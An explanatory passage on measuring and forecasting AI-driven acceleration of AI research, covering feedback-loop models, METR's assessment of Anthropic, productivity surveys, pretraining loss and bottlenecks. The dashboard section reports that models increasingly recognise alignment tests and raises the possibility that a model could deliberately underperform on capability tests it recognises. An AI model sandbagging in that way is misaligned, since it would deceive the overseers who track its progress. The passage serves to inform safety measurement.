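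### Before AI does all the research

The test r > 1 applies once AI systems do all the research. People still do much of it, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate whether progress could already speed up without more people or chips. They multiply three quantities: how much software improves with more research effort, how much research effort increases with more capable AI, and how much more capable AI becomes with better software. If the product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating on its own.

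They put the first quantity at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The second therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

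The best available evidence suggests that the gain has been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Studies from around that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's engineers later reported getting about four times as much work done with AI as without it. Over 16 points, that is a compound gain of about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues thought the engineers had very likely overestimated their gain, but even the reported figure is below 15% a point.

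The 9% is an average over more than a year, during which the benefit of each new model was probably growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If the newest models add much more per point than older ones did, a lab could cross the threshold while the average stayed below it.

The loop could also cross the threshold and then fall back below it, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose AI becomes very good at rewriting the low-level code that runs on chips. If this code already reaches half of the chips' theoretical speed, AI can make it at most twice as fast, and further progress depends on other parts of the system. Spurts are most likely in work where checking results takes little compute, such as making a finished model run faster. They are less likely in designing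 new architectures, where testing an idea takes much more.

AI could also get rapidly better at improving AI code without getting much better at most other work. Self-improvement requires only this narrow skill, so AI research could accelerate for some time with little effect on the wider economy.

### Chip design and chip production

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed stock of chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two further loops, one in which AI improves the chips and one in which it makes more of them. The table gives the main delay in each loop and the paper's odds of acceleration.

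| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance that this loop accelerates progress by itself | Chance together with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves training methods, data and other code | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | – |
| Chip design | Does the research of chip designers and equipment makers | Many months to adapt factories and make enough new chips | About 65% | About 75% |
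| Chip production | Builds and runs chip factories with robots | Years to build a factory | About 80% | About 90% |

Davidson and colleagues expect automation to reach the software loop first, then the chip research loop, then the factory loop. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies have detailed records of how their staff do it. Chip research depends more on physical experiments and on specialist knowledge that experts pass on to apprentices. Factories need advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI.

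The slower loops, hardware research and production, are more likely to accelerate. Historically, each doubling of the effort put into hardware research produced about five doublings in the computing power a dollar buys. This figure includes spending on equipment as well as researchers, and it will shrink as chips approach physical limits, but it could fall a long way and still be above 1. In production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so any improvement in the robots themselves favours acceleration, provided that raw materials don't become too scarce. All the odds are judgements, and they leave out regulation and conflict, which could prevent factories from being built.

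The delays are also a reason not to take the r = 2 case too literally. Its second doubling takes 2.8 months, less than a typical large training run. Companies can get some improvements from post-training, which is much quicker, and they can shorten the main run. In Forethought's example, a company that has made training thirty times as efficient uses part of the gain to finish in a third of the time and the rest to train with ten times as much effective compute. Eth and Davidson concluded that training time would probably delay a software explosion, not prevent it. This conclusion depends on each run being shorter than the last. If developers always use the whole gain to train larger models, the delay remains.

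Davidson and colleagues also estimated how far each loop could go before it reached physical limits. Software might increase effective compute by a factor of about ten trillion, chip design by another factor of a million, and chip production by another factor of a hundred thousand, or more with solar power collected in space. These estimates concern engineering that nobody has attempted, so they could be very wrong. If they are even roughly right, a loop that began to accelerate would probably run into delays and shortages long before it reached those limits.

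The loops also differ in how easily outsiders would notice them. AI-designed chips would have to pass through a supply chain that includes firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and new factories are hard to hide. The software loop can run inside a single company on chips it already has, so outsiders might learn of it only when the company told them or released a much better model.

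### When several loops run together

The loops also strengthen one another, since better software helps design chips and better chips speed up software research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), gives a single condition for when a network of such effects produces explosive growth, meaning growth whose percentage rate keeps rising.

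Suppose, for illustration, that a 1% improvement in software increases monthly software progress by 0.8% and monthly progress in chip design by 0.3%, and that a 1% improvement in chips increases chip progress by 0.8% and software progress by 0.3%. For percentage growth to stay constant, a 1% improvement has to increase monthly progress by exactly 1%. Growth in either field alone would fade, because a 1% improvement adds only 0.8%. But when both fields improve by 1%, monthly progress in each rises by 1.1%, so growth in both accelerates.

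For any number of fields, one can write these effects in a square grid with a row and a column for each field. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, growth becomes explosive when the grid's dominant eigenvalue is greater than 1. The eigenvalue measures how strongly all the effects reinforce one another across the whole network, and in the example it is 1.1. With software alone, the grid has a single entry, 1 + λ − β, so the condition is again r > 1.

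More capable AI also raises economic output, part of which pays for chips and research that make AI more capable still. This loop can operate even if nobody finds a better algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues observe that it already operates within individual companies, because a developer with a better model earns more and can buy more chips. It is likely to be slower than the software loop, since customers need time to adopt the product and companies need time to build data centres.

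In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, the working paper combines full automation of software research with only 5% automation in other sectors. Growth reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that it becomes infinite, as it does in the r = 2 case. The six-year figure is no more reliable than the earlier figure of the fourteenth month, but the simulation is useful for showing that a small amount of automation elsewhere can help push the whole system past the threshold. This result can hold even if there are tasks that AI can't yet do, as long as automation spreads to them quickly enough. However, GovAI found no empirical data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they would slow everything else. A software loop that fades on its own could therefore speed up again years later, after AI has improved the chips or generated the money to buy more.

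## Measuring acceleration inside a company

A company's staff can produce much more work without its models improving much faster. Suppose AI lets engineers write eight times as much code, but their experiments still have to wait for chips, so the team finds useful improvements only twice as fast as before. If better software used to account for half the progress in the company's models and larger training runs for the other half, the models will improve one and a half times as fast. If the company also bought extra chips that year, part of this increase came from those chips rather than from AI doing research.

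An early-warning system has to distinguish busier staff, faster research, faster progress in the models, and progress caused by AI. Staff activity is the easiest to measure and tends to rise first, so an alarm based on it will go off too often. Progress in the models matters most but may not show until after months of training.

### Lines of code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day to the company's codebase as in 2024. Output per engineer had stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when Claude could work alone for longer. Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

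Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what the figure would imply for research if a new line of code were worth as much as an old one. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, such as thinking and reading results, and that AI helps only with the code. With C for code output and N for the other work, the Cobb-Douglas form gives:

research output = C^0.5 · N^0.5

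If C is eight times as large and N stays the same, research output rises by √8, or about 2.8 times.

The estimated productivity gain depends surprisingly little on how well code can replace other work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers will spend less of their time coding as it gets faster. In one such case, AI would have to make coding 23 times as fast to produce eight times the code, and the time saved would make researchers about 2.7 times as productive. If code is a good replacement, they will spend more of their time coding, so a fivefold speedup could produce the same amount of code and make them about 2.9 times as productive.

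The assumption that all lines are equally useful is much weaker. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by the central value of 1.83 would reduce Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4 and the uplift to 2.1. Engineers also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Nate Rush, one of Kwa's colleagues, thought it possible that engineers were producing about 2.5 times as much useful code, which would mean an uplift of only 1.6. Kwa settled on an uplift of about 2.5, and others at METR disagreed.

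However, longer code doesn't easily explain the recent growth. Output per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI was writing most of the code, and it rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. Wordiness alone could explain that rise only if models had become about three times as wordy in six months.

### Staff estimates

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked how the company had worded the question and how long people had spent answering it. METR (2026) had similar objections to an earlier Anthropic staff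 survey, including that its sample was small.

Even honest reports of how much AI speeds up work can overstate how much value it adds. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week has worked much faster, but has produced little extra value if the project hardly needed one. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value, depending on how the question was worded.

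METR's own employees gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew its earlier findings about overconfidence. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It recommended that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers about the value of employees' work, and rely less on employees' self-reports.

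The earlier findings came from a trial in which METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on tasks that experienced open-source developers had chosen from their own projects. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

A second trial suggests that this slowdown no longer holds. It began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI had cut task times by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new recruits, though neither result ruled out a slight slowdown. The true gain was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, and other developers refused to take part in the trial.

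Trials like this get harder to run as AI gets more useful. An AI company could require its own researchers to take part, but if AI quadrupled their output, they would get only a quarter as much done in each week without it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Code output and staff estimates don't show whether the models themselves are improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) investigated this from inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

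*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as calling the access unprecedented. The access included measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good answers), scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model.

The main measure that METR could publish was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index of this kind estimates the difficulty of many benchmarks and the ability of many models together, so it can keep rising after models have mastered the easier tests. METR compared two periods:

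acceleration factor = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025

The estimated acceleration factor was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. By this estimate, Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier pace. But the interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of analysing the data. Other analysis choices gave factors from 1.1, barely an acceleration, to 2.9.

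METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a factor nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) had treated a threefold increase in the pace of progress as a possible sign that AI was transforming research.

The factor fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The difference matters to anyone judging the whole industry from one company.

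Bot Mutiny reports that METR guessed AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. METR thought other factors had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, although researchers described "signs of life".

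Readers can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR disclosed that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Publishing it might not have settled the matter, since METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

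There were other limits. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of the METR team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. METR still disagreed with Anthropic publicly. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

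### Other explanations for the rise

A company can raise its scores once by training a larger model, without any lasting change in the pace of its research. Mythos Preview was the first in a family of larger Claude models. Anthropic calculated that it scored 5.8 points above the earlier trend, while the smaller Opus 4.7, released later, scored only one point above it.

Mowshowitz accepted that the public models alone could support this explanation, but not with the internal models included. Adding the newer internal models raised the estimated factor from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fit the data quite well. Both explanations may be partly right, and the continuing acceleration factor may be below 1.9.

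The forum writer nostalgebraist suggested that Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, 2024, a thread that has continued into 2026). OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's rate of improvement also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's could have come from the same improvement in training, a year later.

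This would help explain why the factor for all developers is only 1.4. It also fits METR's warning that Anthropic's earlier pace may have been unusually slow. It is harder to reconcile with the 80% that METR attributed to AI, but METR's reasons for that number are redacted.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepted that progress had sped up but disputed how much of the acceleration was due to AI. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but researchers use separate compute for experiments. A company has a strong incentive to give its researchers more of this compute when they become faster, and Tadepalli calculated that accounting for the increase would reduce AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since AI may be the reason the company assigned the extra chips. But a company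 planning for a surge would want to measure the two effects separately, because it can take chips away from researchers without taking away their AI.

### What doubled progress implies about researchers

Cotra (2026) worked backwards from METR's result in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, and argued that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

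The argument begins with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. When two quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add (on a logarithmic scale):

growth in effective compute = growth in training compute + growth in software efficiency

Suppose software and training compute each used to add one unit a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four and training compute still adds one, software has to add three, which is three times as fast as before. If software used to provide two-thirds of the growth, it has to become 2.5 times as fast. Because the size and cause of the speedup were uncertain, Cotra used a range of 2 to 3.

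Software progress in turn depends on both labour and experiment compute. If that compute is fixed and α is again labour's share in the Cobb-Douglas formula, then:

labour uplift = (acceleration in software progress)^(1/α)

Cotra assumed that labour and compute matter equally, so α is 0.5 and the uplift is the square of the acceleration, or 4 to 9. The table shows how much the uplift depends on α.

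| Labour's share (α) | Uplift if software progress is 2× as fast | 2.5× as fast | 3× as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4.0 | 6.3 | 9.0 |
| 0.33 | 8.0 | 15.6 | 27.0 |

The last row uses the estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. A 27-fold uplift is hard to believe, so if the share is that low, software progress has probably sped up less than threefold.

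The table also assumes that compute for experiments has grown no faster than before, which Tadepalli doubted. If experiment compute has doubled relative to its earlier trend, then with Tadepalli's α of 0.55, the uplift needed to make software progress 2.5 times as fast falls from 5.3 to about 3.

Cotra's last step accounts for diminishing returns. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the human workforce grows at about its old rate, so the uplift has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimated, with wide uncertainty, that the uplift needed by now is about 10.

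The growth equation gives a rough check. Suppose α is 0.5, and software efficiency used to triple each year but progress is now 2.5 times as fast. If r is 1, the required uplift starts at 6.3, reaches about 11 after two months and exceeds 30 after six. If r is 2, it reaches only about 14 after six months. An uplift of 10 is therefore reasonable if the acceleration is recent or ideas are getting harder to find only slowly. Otherwise something else must be contributing, and extra compute for experiments is an obvious candidate.

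Cotra pointed out that Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold uplift. This is weaker support than it seems, because people tend to report how much faster they work, while the calculation needs how much more value they produce. If the staff exaggerate as much as the gap between speed and value in METR's survey suggests, the uplift would be between sixfold and eightfold, which is still very large. Cotra compared a tenfold uplift to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which is worth much more than giving each of them a team of ten.

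Working forwards from uplift gives a lower result. Kwa calculated that an uplift of 2.8, the simple estimate from code output, would speed up research progress by a factor of about 1.8 with an α of 0.55. If software provides half of overall progress, the models would improve only about 1.4 times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI*, written earlier in 2026, estimated that engineers were working 1.6 times as fast and that this had sped up overall progress by only about 15%. Either uplift rose steeply during the year, or the index overstates how much faster Anthropic's models are improving.

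### Pretraining loss

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure that doesn't depend on benchmarks, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He proposed that developers adopt this measure as a shared basis for safety standards, and acknowledged that the data would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

Loss, or log-perplexity, measures how well a base model, fresh from its main training run, predicts text:

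log-perplexity = average of −log(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

OpenAI tested how well its models predict a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. A model that always predicted the correct token with certainty would score zero. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these scores are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to about 47% for the third model.

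*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined the scores of 13 models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and between five and six months at the new one.

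Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the compute and data used in training, would suggest a slowdown. Each further increase in compute usually reduces loss by less, so even a steady decline requires compute to grow quickly or software to improve quickly. Reasoning before answering doesn't reduce this loss, so nostalgebraist's explanation for Anthropic's acceleration doesn't directly explain OpenAI's, though reasoning models may have helped produce better training data.

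Nobody knows how much ability a given reduction in loss adds, and the amount may change as loss gets lower, so loss falling seven times as fast does not mean that the models are improving seven times as fast. With thirteen models spread over about four years, the second trend also has few data points, so one unusually large training run could make it much steeper.

The record also doesn't separate better software from more compute. To measure software progress, a company can track how much compute it needs to reach the same loss. If last year's methods needed 100 units to reach a loss of 0.80 and this year's need 25, software has become four times as efficient, however much the company spent on its largest model. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a response whose writer wasn't sure that perplexity was the right basis for pacing AI development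 but preferred it to compute alone, because much of the acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

### What a dashboard should track

No single measure is reliable enough to trigger a response to a surge, but their errors differ, so a company can compare them. A basic dashboard might look like this:

| Quantity | Measure | Likely source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Staff activity | Code added, experiments started, hours of agent work | Wordy code and work of little value |
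| Research speed | Time people need for the same task with older and newer models | Tasks that are too short or too tidy |
| Software efficiency | Training compute needed to reach a fixed loss | Test text leaking into the training data |
| Model capability | Scores on private tasks, including those of unreleased models | Training that resembles the tests |
| Inputs other than AI | Headcount, training compute and experiment compute, each recorded separately | Chips assigned because AI made researchers faster |

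The capability index is probably too slow to be the main alarm. dprkay read the recent trend on METR's chart as about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before the acceleration. The acceleration therefore adds a little over one point a month, less than the gap of about 1.6 points between what appear to be two versions of the same model. A real doubling in the rate of progress could take several months to stand out from ordinary variation. A lab can measure software efficiency and research speed more often, because neither measurement requires a new frontier model.

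A company could estimate how much of the change is due to AI by restricting some employees' access to it. METR suggested withdrawing some survey respondents' access for a month to make questions about AI's value more realistic. A less disruptive version would give randomly chosen teams the previous model for a few weeks and compare their results with everyone else's. This would measure only what the newest model adds, but that is the part most likely to reveal a surge.

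Benchmark scores on the dashboard can overstate or understate acceleration. If a developer trains its models on tasks resembling the tests, scores will improve faster than its research does, which may cause a false alarm. If the models already score close to the maximum, the tests may miss a real surge. METR warned that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly close to that limit.

Epoch AI found signs that the acceleration that came with reasoning models was uneven. Progress sped up on three of its four capability measures but stayed on its old trend on the fourth. That measure used WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test that allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent training hasn't focused on that kind of work, which may explain the difference. A company should therefore also check whether progress speeds up on tasks unlike those it trains on.

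Models may also recognise when they are being tested. A November 2026 study in METR's *Notes* compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looks fake. The study did not show that models hide their abilities. But a model with a reason to do so could deliberately perform badly on the capability tests it recognised, making the dashboard understate actual progress. Records of the model's ordinary work for researchers would help reveal this.

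## What could stall the loop, and what forecasters expect

Anthropic's models may be improving twice as fast as before, but the pace won't necessarily keep rising. Automation removes the easiest delays first, so the steps it can't speed up take a growing share of the total time.

### Steps that stay slow

Amdahl's law gives the limit. Gene Amdahl, a computer engineer, argued in the 1960s that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can run side by side. If a share p of any job becomes s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then:

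overall speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

Suppose AI makes 90% of a lab's work ten times as fast. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 19, ten for the work AI can't speed up and nine for the rest, so the lab works about 5.3 times as fast. If AI did its part a thousand times as fast, the other ten hours would remain, so the overall speedup would still be slightly under tenfold.

Anthropic, for example, expects its engineers to stop writing code and only review it, at which point the company can't move faster than they can review. Suppose a change used to take three hours to write and one to review. If Claude writes it in 18 minutes, the change takes 1.3 hours, about a third of the old time. Even if Claude wrote it instantly, the process would be only four times as fast.

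However, p can change. Claude also reviews code, and if its help cuts the engineer's hour of review to thirty minutes, the speedup rises to five. But a company in a hurry may let its engineers stop reading the code before the automated reviewer is good enough. In Anthropic's own test, that reviewer would have missed about two-thirds of the bugs behind past incidents.

Anthropic argued that progress would compound even if Claude never learned to choose research directions well, because setting direction is only a single-digit percentage of the work. If the figure is 5% and AI does everything else instantly, research can go at most 20 times as fast. An open-ended explosion would be impossible if people had to keep doing a fixed share of the work, but a company's planning and review could fail long before research reached that speed.

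Each turn of the loop also takes time, mostly for training. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), growth can't become infinite unless that time shrinks rapidly towards zero, but it can still be faster than exponential. For example, if each generation takes three months and four successive generations multiply the software's efficiency by 2, 4, 8 and 16, it becomes 1,024 times as efficient in a year. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert predicted a year or more of rapid progress at the leading labs but no fast takeoff.

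### Whether thought can replace chips

Two inputs, such as researchers and computing power, are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if each needs the other. Researchers can replace some computing by designing experiments more carefully or by dropping weak ideas before testing them. But some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones. If only a large test can reveal this, extra researchers have to wait for chips.

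Economists measure how easily inputs replace each other with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Below 1 the inputs are complements, and above 1 they are substitutes. If researchers (L) and experiment compute (E) matter equally at the start, a common formula is:

research effort = (½·L^ρ + ½·E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 1 it becomes the Cobb-Douglas form. The table shows how much research effort grows if a lab adds automated researchers but no chips.

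| Number of researchers | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1× | 1.8× | 3.2× | 4.6× |
| 100× | 1× | 2.0× | 10× | 35× |
| 1,000× | 1× | 2.0× | 32× | 330× |

The column for 0.5 is Amdahl's law again, with half the work depending on chips.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If the price of labour doubles relative to the price of compute, a company's compute per employee should rise by a factor of 2^σ. That is a factor of about 6 if σ is 2.58, and no change if σ is 0.

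Their 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, gave two conflicting estimates of σ. It was 2.58 when they counted raw computing, so chips and researchers were good substitutes. It fell to −0.10 when they instead counted how many experiments near the size of the newest models a lab could run. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make the two inputs perfect complements.

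The answers conflict because frontier models grew faster than computing got cheaper. An hour of chip time cost less each year, but a frontier-scale experiment cost more, and its price rose faster than wages. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on computing. They seem to have switched to the cheaper input if chip hours are what matters, or paid more for something they couldn't do without if frontier experiments are.

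The data can't settle which view is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same year that is almost the reverse, with about nine-tenths of OpenAI's research and development compute going to work other than final training runs, though the two sources may separate research from training differently. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true one had stayed constant, but if it changed much, the frontier estimate could be badly wrong.

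Other evidence is also mixed. GovAI noted that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and better methods might let them predict more. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much chip time as the best human expert, so good judgement can save compute, at least in experiments that fit on one chip. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms made pretraining about 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models and 2.5 times for frontier models. If the largest gains appear only at large scale, a lab with a fixed stock of chips may miss them.

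GovAI also argued that research labour must matter a great deal, since progress would probably slow dramatically if labs had a tenth as many researchers. That is true, but it doesn't show that having ten times as many would speed progress up dramatically. If σ is 0.5, losing nine-tenths of the researchers cuts research effort by more than 80%, while multiplying them by ten less than doubles it.

### Research taste

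Some sceptics think AI will master every part of research except the most important one, judging which ideas are valuable. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews held in August and September 2025. One interviewee, a doctoral student, said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable. Experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which are which, and the student thought machine-learning models tend to learn what is typical rather than what is exceptional. Two other interviewees thought models could easily produce ideas but would have trouble recognising the good ones.

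Models seem weaker at research judgment than at coding. In the TASTE comparison, Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers about which proposal was better only 60% of the time. GPT-6 also fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days, according to GovAI.

Anthropic responds that AI research seldom depends on flashes of insight. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks and fix it. Anthropic also suggests that research taste may be another skill that models lack at first and later acquire, as they did with explaining jokes and solving riddles.

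That comparison is only partly convincing. Models could learn about jokes from an enormous amount of text, but most failed research ideas leave no published record. But many AI experiments produce a result within days, so a company can train a model on its own successes and failures. GovAI cites work in which AI systems were sometimes better than people at predicting which research ideas would succeed.

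Training of this kind still needs a definition of success. Cindy Wu, replying on social media to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argued that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that models can't cheat on. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answered that good measures already exist. One is how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and others might be how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game or how many open mathematical problems it solves. This answer is strongest for pretraining, where prediction is the goal itself, and weaker for judgement and honesty, which have no equally simple score.

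### Skills that need the outside world

A lab could fully automate its research and still produce models that are poor at most other work. Reed (2026) argued in *The Goodhart Singularity* that models get good at what they can practise, and that AI companies lack the data for them to practise most things. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. An isolated AI that improved itself against tests would seem to approach superintelligence while mostly learning to pass them.

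Programming is unusual because the text of a program is the work. For most jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work step by step. Reed compared this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Learning more from each example wouldn't help much where there are no examples.

Human or AI researchers confined to a data centre may not be able to tell whether a simulation rewards the right behaviour. Even in programming, Reed noted, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a well-known benchmark. In business or politics, researchers would lack information such as how millions of people will respond to something new, which doesn't exist until someone tries it. Reed concluded that broad superintelligence would require slow and expensive use of AI throughout the economy, but admitted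 that part of the argument was a guess.

Patel agreed that current models are worse than people at almost everything, but pointed out that GPT-6 does nearly everything better than GPT-3 did. General methods often begin with a narrow purpose. Researchers invented the Transformer for translation and developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming. Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

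Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, also compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. That seems to favour Reed, but the data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially, which AI systems could also learn to do. Filtering can't supply records that nobody has made, however, so the study provides little evidence about skills such as negotiation.

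Both could be right about different skills. GovAI expects fast progress where a computer can check the answer and slower progress where feedback comes from the physical world, as in biology. Reed inferred that policymakers may be wrong to focus on automated research and on how companies use models internally. That inference doesn't hold for hacking, because an AI system can practise hacking inside a data centre, and the skill is dangerous even without broader abilities.

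### How strong the loop is now

Ramez Naam, a technology forecaster and science fiction author, accepts that AI is helping to improve itself but thinks the effect is much too weak to cause an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He argued that progress gets harder over time and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI might be needed just to prevent a slowdown.

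Naam used the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but their own figures put the loop closer to sustaining itself. They estimate that each point of capability raises productivity by 9%, and a self-sustaining loop requires 15%, so the loop would need to be only about 1.7 times as strong. This result depends heavily on whether Anthropic's staff were right to report a fourfold gain, because the 9% is based on that report. If the true gain were 1.6-fold, the loop would need to be five times as strong, and if it were 1.3-fold, about nine times.

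Naam also wrote in September that there were no signs of acceleration, but in November OpenAI's record of pretraining loss and METR's assessment of Anthropic both showed signs of it. Neither result shows that the acceleration will sustain itself.

Two weeks after METR's report, Naam (2026) returned to the dispute over task horizons in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. A task horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that an AI system completes with a given reliability. Naam compared a projection from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's records of everyday work. For 80% reliability at the start of September, the projection was 26.7 hours. That was 133 times the central estimate from OpenAI's records (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one from Google's (about 9 minutes).

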